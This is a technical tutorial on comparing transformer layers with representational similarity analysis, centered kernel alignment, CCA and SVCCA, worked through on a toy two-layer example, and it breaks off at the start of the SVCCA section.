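# Representational similarity analysis and model stitching for comparing transformer layers

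## What is compared when two layers are compared

Researchers use representational similarity analysis and model stitching to compare how two neural network layers, in one model or in two, represent the same inputs. Both methods are applied to transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. Representational similarity analysis is one of a family of scores that compare the numbers two layers produce for a shared set of inputs. Stitching feeds the output of one model's lower layers into another model's upper layers through a small connecting map, and the joined model's performance is the measure of similarity.

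Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, listed questions that motivate such comparisons, including whether two networks of the same design learn similar internal states when they start training from different random weights, and whether the layers of differently built networks correspond. Their experiments, like much of the founding work, mostly used convolutional image classifiers, which sort small photographs into a handful of classes. These results need a separate check before anyone applies them to language models.

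### The output of a transformer layer

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding. The length of that vector is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part updates each token's vector using that vector and the vectors of other tokens (only earlier ones, in models that generate text from left to right). The feed-forward part makes a further update to each token's vector using that vector alone.

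The model adds these updates to the vector and never overwrites it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream, and put its width at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In a slightly simplified form of the notation in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream at one token after layer ℓ is

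h(ℓ) = h(0) + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(ℓ)

where h(0) is the embedding and Δ(k) is everything that layer k added. "The output of layer ℓ" usually means this whole sum, although one can also record a single update. Two neighbouring layers therefore share every term but one, and unless the last update is large, they will look alike for that reason alone.

### The activation matrix

To compare layers, a researcher runs a fixed set of inputs through the model, records one vector per input at the chosen layer, and stacks the vectors into a table called the activation matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), defines this matrix as having N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per coordinate of the layer's output. The matrices for two layers must have the same inputs in the same row order, but they can have different numbers of columns,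 as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes for one common score.

A toy pair of layers with four inputs will serve as an example throughout:

| Input | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −1 |

Layer Y keeps the first coordinate of layer X and drops the second. Suppose the inputs are sentences, the first coordinate is 1 for English and −1 for French, and the second is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement. X then encodes both the language and the sentence type, while Y encodes only the language. X places the inputs at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and Y places them at two points 2 apart, one for each language.

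The obvious way to compare two activation matrices would be column by column. It fails because, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) puts it, there is "no natural correspondence" between the hidden neurons of different networks. For transformers this is a theorem. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the entire residual stream and leave the model's predictions exactly as they were. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that Q times its transpose Qᵀ gives the identity. The construction runs as follows:

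- Multiply the embedding table by Q, so that every starting vector x becomes xQ.
- Replace each input matrix W of a layer by QᵀW. Since xQQᵀW = xW, the layer computes what it computed before.
- Multiply each layer's output matrix (and its bias, if it has one) by Q, so that the update fits the rotated stream to which the model adds it.
- Multiply the final matrix, which turns vectors into predictions, by Qᵀ to undo the rotation.

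A normalisation step sits between these parts. In many models it is RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length (up to a constant), and a rotation does not change lengths. The rotated copy makes the same predictions as the original, but its columns may not resemble the original's at all.

LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rotation argument does not apply directly here, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which the argument applies. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the symmetry to matrices Q with more columns than rows, which yield a wider model with the same function.

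In practice, the coordinates are less arbitrary than the theorem allows. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates have special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales each coordinate's steps separately. But this gives no reason for coordinate 7 to play the same role in two separately trained models. It may also play different roles in two layers of the same model. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites measurements in which the step from one layer to the next is a rotation plus a remainder.

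*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that transformers of one architecture, trained from different random starts, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If that held generally, a method that ignores rotations would remove exactly the right amount of variation. The claim is still a hypothesis because the evidence comes from very small models, the largest with about 70 million parameters.

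### Choices made before any score

Each token in a text has its own vector, so researchers have to decide what counts as a row. One option is to make every token a row. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes this procedure. The researchers took the same token positions across all their texts, left out padding (filler that brings texts to equal length), and stacked the vectors in the same order for every recording site. A few texts then supply many rows, but the rows no longer match if two models split text into tokens differently.

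Researchers can instead reduce each text to one vector, which they call pooling. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) lists the usual methods. For encoders such as BERT, which process a text in both directions, researchers often use the vector of a special summary token. For left-to-right models, they often use the last token's vector, the only one that can draw on the whole text. Averaging over all tokens works for either kind. In experiments on descriptions of colours, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that averaging and taking the maximum over tokens behaved similarly, whereas last-token results could be unstable and varied by model.

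Averaging can also hide differences between words. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during debugging, plain averages in left-to-right models gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 (the maximum) for practically any pair of words, including random pairs. A single early token had such large values that it dominated the average, so the researchers had to exclude the first position.

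The choice of tokens can more than double the measured similarity between two layers. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave 1,024 image captions to the language model Qwen3-14B, asked it to imagine each scene, and compared its final-layer vectors with those of an image model given the pictures. The similarity score was 0.410 when they averaged the language model's vectors over the tokens it generated, but only 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt tokens, even though the prompt contained the caption. Averaging over the generated tokens also scored higher than using any one of them, while averaging over the prompt tokens brought no gain. The model, layer, captions and similarity measure were the same in both cases, so a similarity score means little unless its author reports which tokens were used.

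The comparison also depends on where in the layer the vectors are recorded. A vector taken after RMSNorm has lost its original length, and most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which stretches some directions more than others and so changes the distances between inputs. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* treats 11 places in each layer as separate sites, including the normalised inputs to both parts of the layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that the recording site mattered in an image classifier with residual connections. Activations recorded just after each addition resembled one another, but those recorded inside the blocks did not, so plotting both together produced a checkered pattern purely because the sites alternated.

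The last choice is which texts to use, and how many. Using too few can make a score high even when the representations are unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) computed centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that runs from 0 to 1, on unrelated random matrices and found that it can approach 1 when the columns far outnumber the rows. A corrected estimator removes this bias, but the choice of texts can still mislead. If only inputs 1 and 3 of the toy pair are used, the English question and the French question, the second coordinate of X never varies. Once each column has its mean subtracted (as most scores require), X and Y then contain exactly the same information, at the same distances. The texts must include both questions and statements to show what Y has lost.

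### Invariance

Since columns have no fixed meaning, a useful score must ignore some differences between activation matrices. An invariance of a score is a change to the activations that leaves the score as it was. Three kinds matter most, and the toy layer X shows what each does:

| Change | Rows of X afterwards | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (√2, 0), (0, −√2), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) | All distances and angles between inputs |
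| Uniform scaling by 10 | (10, 10), (10, −10), (−10, 10), (−10, −10) | Angles, and the ratios between distances |
| An invertible linear map: second column times 0.01 | (1, 0.01), (1, −0.01), (−1, 0.01), (−1, −0.01) | Whatever another linear map can recover |

"Rotation" here means any orthogonal transformation, including reflections and reorderings of the columns. Under a score that is invariant to rotation, two layers are the same if they arrange the inputs in the same shape at the same size. If the score is also invariant to uniform scaling, the size can differ. If it is invariant to any invertible linear map, the shape can differ too, and two layers are the same if each layer's activations are a linear function of the other's.

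These standards give different results for the squashed version of X in the last row of the table. Inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart in X but 0.02 apart in the squashed version, while inputs 1 and 3 remain 2 apart. The distances in the squashed layer are therefore nearly identical to those in Y. But multiplying its second column by 100 restores X exactly, so a score that ignores invertible linear maps is the same for the squashed layer as for X. Y is not equivalent to X under any of the three standards, because no map can recover the lost coordinate.

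The most permissive standard treats two layers as equivalent if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. The argument for it is that the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which could undo any such map and leave the network's behavior unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues give two replies. The practical one is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, every score with this invariance gives the same result for every such layer, provided its rows are linearly independent. With four inputs and four independent columns, for example, some invertible matrix turns any such table into any other. A model several thousand coordinates wide meets the width condition when it is compared on a thousand texts.

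Their other reply is that scale carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns. In their image classifiers, networks that started from different random weights also agreed on their directions of largest variation. They concluded that a score should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling. The scaling has to be uniform because rotations combined with separate rescalings of the coordinates can produce any invertible linear map.

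Transformers give a further reason to side with them. Rotating the residual stream is an exact symmetry, as Ashkboos and colleagues prove. Doubling the stream is also a symmetry if every update doubles too, because RMSNorm divides out the factor of two. Stretching the stream in only one direction changes the relative lengths of vectors, so normalisation gives different results and the next layer's matrix cannot in general undo the stretch.

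Existing scores differ in which transformations of a layer's representations leave them unchanged. According to the survey's overview, CKA is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling, while canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for matching directions in two layers, is unchanged by any invertible linear map. For representational similarity analysis (RSA), the invariances depend on how the researcher measures the distance between two inputs.

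### Similar representations and similar behaviour

Representational similarity is how alike two layers' activations are on the same inputs, while functional similarity is how alike two models' outputs are. Measures of functional similarity need no invariances, because each output column has a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues warn that a score that ignores column order would rate two classifiers as equivalent even if they put all their confidence in different classes.

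Either kind of similarity can occur without the other. Suppose one model contains layer X, another contains layer Y, and both can identify the language of a sentence perfectly. They are functionally alike on this task even though their layers differ. Now suppose two models both contain layer X, but the upper layers of one output the language of a sentence and those of the other output whether it is a question. These models produce different outputs even though the layers being compared are identical.

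Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of score need not correlate. The only inference they allow is that if outputs differ strongly, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the gap. Similar outputs are much weaker evidence about representations, since two models may agree on easy inputs and differ on unusual ones. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which reviews similar work on brains and minds, also leaves open whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour. It cites a study of learning from few examples in which the models most and least similar to humans both did better than those in between.

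### Reading a similarity heatmap

Researchers usually compute a score for every pair of layers and plot the results as a heatmap. For a single model, the rows and columns both list its layers in order. With a score such as CKA, the two halves of the heatmap mirror each other, and the diagonal is always 1 because each layer is compared with itself, so only the cells off the diagonal are informative. If similarity falls steadily with distance from the diagonal, the representation changes gradually with depth. A square block of high similarity along the diagonal means that a run of consecutive layers resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.

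Kornblith and colleagues used a heatmap of the similarity between every pair of layers to diagnose an image classifier that they had made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. More than half of its layers looked very similar to the last one. To test whether those layers were useful, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. The heatmap alone could not have shown that the later layers added little, since even a small change in the activations may matter for the task.

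A heatmap comparing two models has one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns. It may be rectangular, it need not be symmetric, and no cell has to equal 1. A bright line from corner to corner is therefore an empirical result, and it means that layers at the same relative depth correspond. Kornblith and colleagues found such a line when they used CKA to compare image classifiers with the same architecture but different random initializations. CCA did not show this structure on the same activations. When the networks differed in depth, the CKA results suggested that the deeper network's extra layers fit between those of the shallower one.

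## Comparing distances among inputs with RSA and CKA

Each row in two layers' activation matrices belongs to the same input in both, but the columns have no natural correspondence. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) rely only on the correspondence between rows. Each method turns a layer's activations into a table with one cell for every pair of inputs, then compares the two layers' tables.

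RSA comes from neuroscience. A brain scanner records activity in many small volumes of tissue, and no one knows which unit of a computer model should match which volume. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, therefore proposed comparing the dissimilarities between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. They demonstrated the idea by relating brain scans of people's responses to visual objects to a range of computational models. The method also works within a single model. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list comparisons between stages of processing among its uses, and a transformer's stages are its layers.

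### RSA step by step

A researcher first calculates the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs in each of the two layers. Each layer's results form a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. Its diagonal contains only zeros, because no input differs from itself, and its two halves mirror each other, so the researcher keeps only the cells above the diagonal. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, gives the number of these cells as N(N − 1)/2 for N inputs. The researcher then lists their values for each layer and correlates the two lists.

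For the toy pair, with squared distances as the dissimilarity, the lists have six entries:

| Pair of inputs | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (both English) | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (both questions) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 (nothing in common) | 8 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 (nothing in common) | 8 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 (both statements) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 (both French) | 4 | 0 |

The mean is 16/3 for X and 8/3 for Y. Once we subtract the means, the products of the paired entries sum to 32/3, and the squares in each column sum to 64/3. The Pearson correlation is therefore (32/3)/(64/3) = 0.5.

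According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the 2008 method used Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank so that only the order of the distances matters. It also gives 0.5 for the toy pair, because each list contains only two distinct values, and ranking them shifts and rescales the list without changing the correlation.

An RSA score is hard to interpret without knowing which correlation was used. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, tie the choice of correlation to what the researcher wants to compare. Spearman's suits a hypothesis about the order of the distances, and Pearson's suits one about their relative sizes. If a model predicts equal distances for different pairs of inputs, as layer Y does, they recommend a third coefficient,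 Kendall's τ-a. It is the number of pairs of distances that the two layers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The six distances make 15 pairs. The layers agree on 4 and disagree on none, and the other 11 are tied in at least one layer, so τ-a is 4/15, or about 0.27.

The choice of dissimilarity also matters. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's introduction to the method describes a measure common in neuroscience, 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns. It is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. This measure is a poor fit for transformers because it depends on the coordinates. Correlating two rows involves subtracting each row's mean from its entries, and a rotation changes that mean. For example, input 1 of layer X is (1, 1). Subtracting its mean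 leaves (0, 0), so its correlation with any other input is undefined. After the 45-degree rotation, the same input is (√2, 0), and its correlation distance from input 2 is 0. Since rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's predictions unchanged, Euclidean distance is the safer choice.

The lists of distances also contain less independent data than their length suggests. A thousand texts give 499,500 distances, but these are not independent because each text contributes to 999 of them. An ordinary significance test on the correlation would treat them as about half a million separate observations.

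### Linear CKA

CKA starts from inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two rows is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large and positive when two inputs lie far from the origin in the same direction, and negative when they lie in opposite directions. Moving the origin changes inner products but not distances, so the researcher first centres the activations by subtracting each column's mean. The toy layers are already centred.

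The table of all inner products is the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ for layer X and L = YYᵀ for layer Y:

| Input | Row of K | Row of L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 2, −2, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 3 | 0, −2, 2, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The overlap of the two tables is the sum of their cell-by-cell products. Each row contributes 4, so the total is 16. This total would grow if either layer's activations were scaled up, so CKA divides it by the size of each table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared cells. K has eight cells of magnitude 2, which gives √32 = 4√2, and L has sixteen cells of magnitude 1, which gives 4. Linear CKA is therefore 16/(4√2 × 4), or about 0.71. If each table is treated as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited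 Neurons* (2025) also gives this interpretation.

The same score can come from comparing columns. Kornblith and colleagues use the identity

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal and ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The first step holds because Gram matrices are symmetric. The second moves Yᵀ from the end of the product to the front, which never changes the trace. Putting X in place of Y shows that ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, so the two forms of the score agree:

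linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The entries of YᵀX are, up to a constant, the covariances between the columns of Y and those of X. In the toy pair, the only column of Y has a dot product of 4 with the first column of X and 0 with the second, so the numerator is again 4² + 0² = 16. XᵀX has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is 4√2, and YᵀY is 4.

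The number of tokens and the width determine which form takes less compute and memory. For 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, a Gram matrix has ten billion entries, while XᵀX has about 17 million.

The name CKA comes from a more general version. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and the inner product is the linear kernel. For any two kernel tables K and L, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is

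HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where n is the number of inputs and H is the matrix that subtracts means (the identity minus 1/n in every cell). Statisticians introduced HSIC as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. CKA is HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L). The toy values are 16/9, 32/9 and 16/9, and the ninths cancel to leave 0.71. With a linear kernel, as Kornblith and colleagues note, the result is identical to the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s.

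### Why RSA and CKA give different values

The toy pair scores 0.5 by RSA and 0.71 by CKA, although distances and inner products carry nearly the same information. The squared distance between inputs i and j follows directly from the Gram matrix:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Double centring subtracts from every cell of D the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. This removes any term that is constant along a row or a column. Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i and Kⱼⱼ along column j, so both vanish, leaving −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor of −2 occurs in both layers and cancels in the cosine.

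*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) concludes from this link that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. A follow-up, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), gives the exact result that RSA with squared Euclidean distances, double centring and a cosine in place of the correlation is linear CKA. The algebra is simple and mathematicians had already published it, but the two research communities seldom cited each other.

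What separates the scores, then, is how each one centres the table. The toy distances give three values:

| How the researcher compares the distance tables | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine, no centring | 0.87 |
| Cosine after double centring (linear CKA) | 0.71 |
| Pearson correlation of the cells above the diagonal (RSA) | 0.50 |

Without centring, the score is high partly because distances are never negative, so any two vectors of distances point in broadly the same direction. Williams gives an example with three inputs where CKA is 0 but the uncentred cosine is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points in a plane.

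The gap between 0.71 and 0.5 comes from the diagonal. In both toy layers every input has the same average distance from the rest, so double centring subtracts one number from the whole table, as Pearson's correlation does. But CKA also includes the diagonal, which RSA leaves out. Every input is at distance zero from itself in every layer, and this agreement accounts for 8 of the 16 units of overlap between K and L. *MVPA 8*, a set of course slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, accordingly tells students always to exclude the diagonal from RSA. The effect shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 sentences of each of the four kinds, the diagonal would be a tiny part of the table and both scores would be about 0.71.

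In larger samples, the remaining differences come from ranking the distances, using a different dissimilarity, and keeping the row and column means, which double centring removes but Pearson's correlation does not. These differences can be modest in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how closely the activity of many brain regions matched vision and language models. Across regions, the results from Pearson-based and Spearman-based RSA correlated at 0.99, and those from CKA and Pearson-based RSA at 0.91. CKA gave higher values to one high-level visual area and lower values to early visual areas, which the researchers attribute to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

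Diedrichsen and colleagues whiten the list of distances before taking the cosine, because distances that share an input have correlated errors. Whitening transforms the distances so that their errors are independent and equally large. With ordinary distance estimates, the result is again linear CKA, so CKA can be seen as a version of RSA that accounts for pairs sharing an input.

### The RBF kernel

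Linear CKA detects only linear relationships. A third toy layer, Z, has the values 1, −1, −1 and 1, with 1 for the English question and the French statement and −1 for the other two sentences. Z is the product of X's two columns, so X determines it completely, but Z has no covariance with either column. Linear CKA between X and Z is therefore 0.

The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

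k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that the score does not depend on the layer's units. Williams shows that using this kernel amounts to replacing each squared distance with 2 − 2k, which rises with the true distance but levels off at 2. Two inputs that are far apart then count much the same as two that are very far apart, and differences among close inputs gain weight.

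In the toy layers the median distance is 2, and the scores against X are as follows:

| Score against layer X | Layer Y | Layer Z |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, squared distances | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| RBF CKA, σ equal to the median distance | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 times the median distance | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The kernel with the wider bandwidth detects a weak relationship between X and Z. With the narrow bandwidth, any two different inputs in X count as equally far apart, so the comparison no longer reflects that Y keeps one of X's directions and Z keeps neither. RSA can be negative, while CKA in its standard form cannot fall below 0. RSA is negative in the table because the pairs that are farthest apart in X are exactly the ones that coincide in Z.

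Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default. A mathematical reason for the similarity is that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, a theorem cited by Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*. They warn that an RBF kernel without a tuned bandwidth may share the linear kernel's weaknesses. In one test, they compared points along a rolled-up sheet (a "Swiss roll") with the same points along an S-shaped curve. CKA detected the correspondence with a smaller σ but not with σ set to the median distance. Yet when they ran the ReSi benchmark on two language models, BERT and ALBERT, CKA ranked ahead of their own method, which compares only near neighbours, so success on synthetic curves does not establish which kernel suits language models.

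### Why high-variance directions dominate

Rewriting linear CKA in terms of principal components shows what it rewards. The principal components of a layer are perpendicular directions in order of variance: the first is the direction along which the inputs vary most, the second is the one with the most remaining variance, and so on. Let uᵢ be the inputs' positions along component i of layer X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the component's variance (up to a constant). The Gram matrix is then a sum with one term per component:

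XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ  and  YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ

where μⱼ and vⱼ are the corresponding quantities for layer Y. The cell-by-cell overlap of uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ is (uᵢ·vⱼ)², the squared correlation between the two components. Multiplying out the two sums gives

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢλᵢ²) √(Σⱼμⱼ²))

The numerator sums the squared correlations between every component of one layer and every component of the other, each weighted by the product of the two components' variances. In the toy pair, X has two components, each with variance λ = 4, and Y has one with variance μ = 4. Y's component correlates perfectly with the first component of X and not at all with the second, so the numerator is 4 × 4 × 1 + 4 × 4 × 0 = 16.

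The products give large components far more weight than their share of the variance. Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 100, and each also has 99 directions with variance 1 that have no counterpart in the other layer. About half of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer, but CKA is 10,000/(10,000 + 99), or 0.99. Suppose instead that the layers share all 99 small directions and differ only in the large one. CKA drops to 99/10,099, or 0.01. A coordinate with extreme values can therefore determine the score almost alone, and language models have such coordinates.

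Rescaling a direction can change the result. Multiplying the second column of X by 0.01 raises its CKA with Y from 0.71 to 1.00 (to two decimal places), even though X still encodes the sentence type and Y does not. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that scaling or duplicating a feature changes its weight in linear CKA. If X held the language coordinate twice, its CKA with Y would be 0.89, although the layer would encode the same information.

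Whether this weighting is a flaw depends on what the largest components represent. The image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues trained from different random starts agreed on their largest components, but not on the smaller ones. Just before the output, they shared about ten dimensions, as many as there were classes of photograph, so the largest components did reflect the task in that case. The experiment does not show the same for language models, whose outputs range over tens of thousands of tokens.

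The formula also links CKA to canonical correlation analysis (CCA). If a researcher first replaces each layer with perpendicular columns of equal length that span the same space, every λᵢ and μⱼ becomes 1, and the numerator is a plain sum of squared correlations. Divided by the number of columns in the narrower layer, that sum is the mean squared correlation that CCA reports. Kornblith and colleagues write the relation as

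mean squared CCA correlation = CKA of the equalised layers × √(p₂/p₁)

where p₁ is the smaller number of columns and p₂ the larger. For two layers of equal width the last factor is 1. Linear CKA is therefore CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, and also RSA with a particular way of centring the distances.

### Too few inputs

Standard CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs relative to the width of the layers, and this bias also comes from the diagonal. Random vectors with many independent coordinates have about the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their Gram matrix has large, similar values on the diagonal and comparatively small ones elsewhere. Two unrelated layers can both have such a matrix, and the cosine between the two matrices is then close to 1.

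*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random matrices with N rows and with P₁ and P₂ columns:

expected CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (N + 1)/P₁)(1 + (N + 1)/P₂))

The researchers paired a random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula gives about 0.07 with 10 columns, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000, although the correct value is always 0. Two unrelated random layers of width 4,096 would score about 0.80 on 1,000 texts and 0.04 on 100,000 tokens. Trained layers should have a smaller bias, because the formula assumes that all columns are independent and vary equally. A layer with most of its variance in a few directions behaves like a narrower one.

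The same researchers checked whether the bias could mislead a real comparison. They compared image classifiers with recordings of people looking at the same pictures, using brain scans for 720 images and magnetic recordings for 1,854. As a control, they shuffled the rows of the brain data so that each picture was matched with the response to a different one. Standard CKA barely changed for the scans and did not change for the magnetic recordings, so most of the apparent similarity was unrelated to the pictures. Anyone comparing two language models can run the same control by shuffling the texts for one of them.

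The remedy is to use an unbiased estimate of HSIC. It sets the diagonal of each kernel table to zero and then centres the remaining cells with slightly different divisors. For a table with cells aᵢⱼ, row sums rᵢ and total s, each cell off the diagonal becomes

aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + s/((n − 1)(n − 2))

and the diagonal stays at zero. The cosine between two such tables is debiased CKA. In the brain study it was about 0 for random and shuffled data, and slightly above 0 for the correctly matched scans. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas resemble the early layers of a classifier and later areas the later layers. For the magnetic recordings it found no similarity even with the correct matching.

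Debiased CKA of the toy pair is 0.5, the same as RSA, because both now leave out the diagonal and every input has the same average distance from the others. For X and Z it is −1. Debiased scores can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value in a small sample usually reflects chance. The correction removes a systematic error, but a sample of four inputs, or even forty, is still unreliable. The final score is also not exactly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates can be biased.

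A large model's activations for a big sample may not fit in memory. Researchers then split the inputs into batches, calculate HSIC(K, L), HSIC(K, K) and HSIC(L, L) for each batch, average each of the three over all batches, and combine the averages into a single CKA score. This works only with the unbiased estimate of HSIC, because averaging reduces random error but does not remove a bias that is the same in every batch. With batches of 256 tokens and a width of 4,096, the formula above gives a standard CKA of 0.94 between two unrelated random layers, and averaging over more batches would not lower it.

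HSIC compares only inputs in the same batch, so if each batch holds the tokens of one document, the score doesn't reflect how either layer separates one document from another. Drawing each batch at random from the whole collection avoids this.

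## Comparing directions with CCA, SVCCA and Procrustes

RSA and CKA avoid the problem that the columns of two layers do not correspond. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and orthogonal Procrustes instead compute a correspondence by finding the directions in the two layers that match best. A direction here is a weighted sum of a layer's columns, which gives one number per input.

### CCA step by step

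CCA first centres both layers. It then finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other, and calls their correlation ρ₁. It finds ρ₂ and later correlations the same way, except that each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer. The process ends when the narrower layer has no directions left, so layers of width 4,096 and 2,048 have 2,048 correlations, each between 0 and 1. The usual score is their mean.

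All the correlations come from a single calculation. Let Q_X be a matrix of perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space as the columns of X, and let Q_Y be the same for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions. As Kornblith and colleagues write it,

mean CCA correlation = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖\* / p₁

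where p₁ is the width of the narrower layer and ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

For the toy pair, Q_X is X/2 and Q_Y is Y/2. Their product is (1, 0), whose only singular value is 1, so CCA is 1, compared with 0.71 for linear CKA. Y has only one direction, the language of the sentence, and X contains it exactly. The sentence type, which Y has lost, does not lower the CCA score because the mean covers only the narrower layer's directions.

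### Why too few inputs give a perfect score

CCA is also 1 for any two layers if one of them is wide enough for the sample. The N entries of a centred column sum to zero, so only N − 1 of them can vary freely. A layer with N − 1 linearly independent centred columns can therefore reproduce any centred column as a weighted sum, so every direction in the other layer has a perfect match.

With the four toy inputs, three independent columns are enough. Suppose one layer holds the language, the sentence type and their product (the layer Z from the previous section), and the other holds the arbitrary numbers 7, 2, −4 and −5. Then

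4.5 × language + 1.5 × sentence type + 1 × product

gives exactly those four numbers, and CCA is 1.

The problem shrinks slowly as the sample grows beyond the layer's width. For two unrelated random layers, the mean squared correlation averages p₂/(N − 1), where p₂ is the width of the wider layer. At width 4,096, this average is about 0.41 for 10,000 tokens and 0.04 for 100,000. The mean of the unsquared correlations is higher.

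### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, reduced the number of directions before comparing them. Their method, singular vector CCA, has two steps:

- Apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to each layer, which gives its principal components, and keep the largest ones until they account for a set share of the variance, commonly 99%.
- Run CCA on the components that remain and average the correlations.

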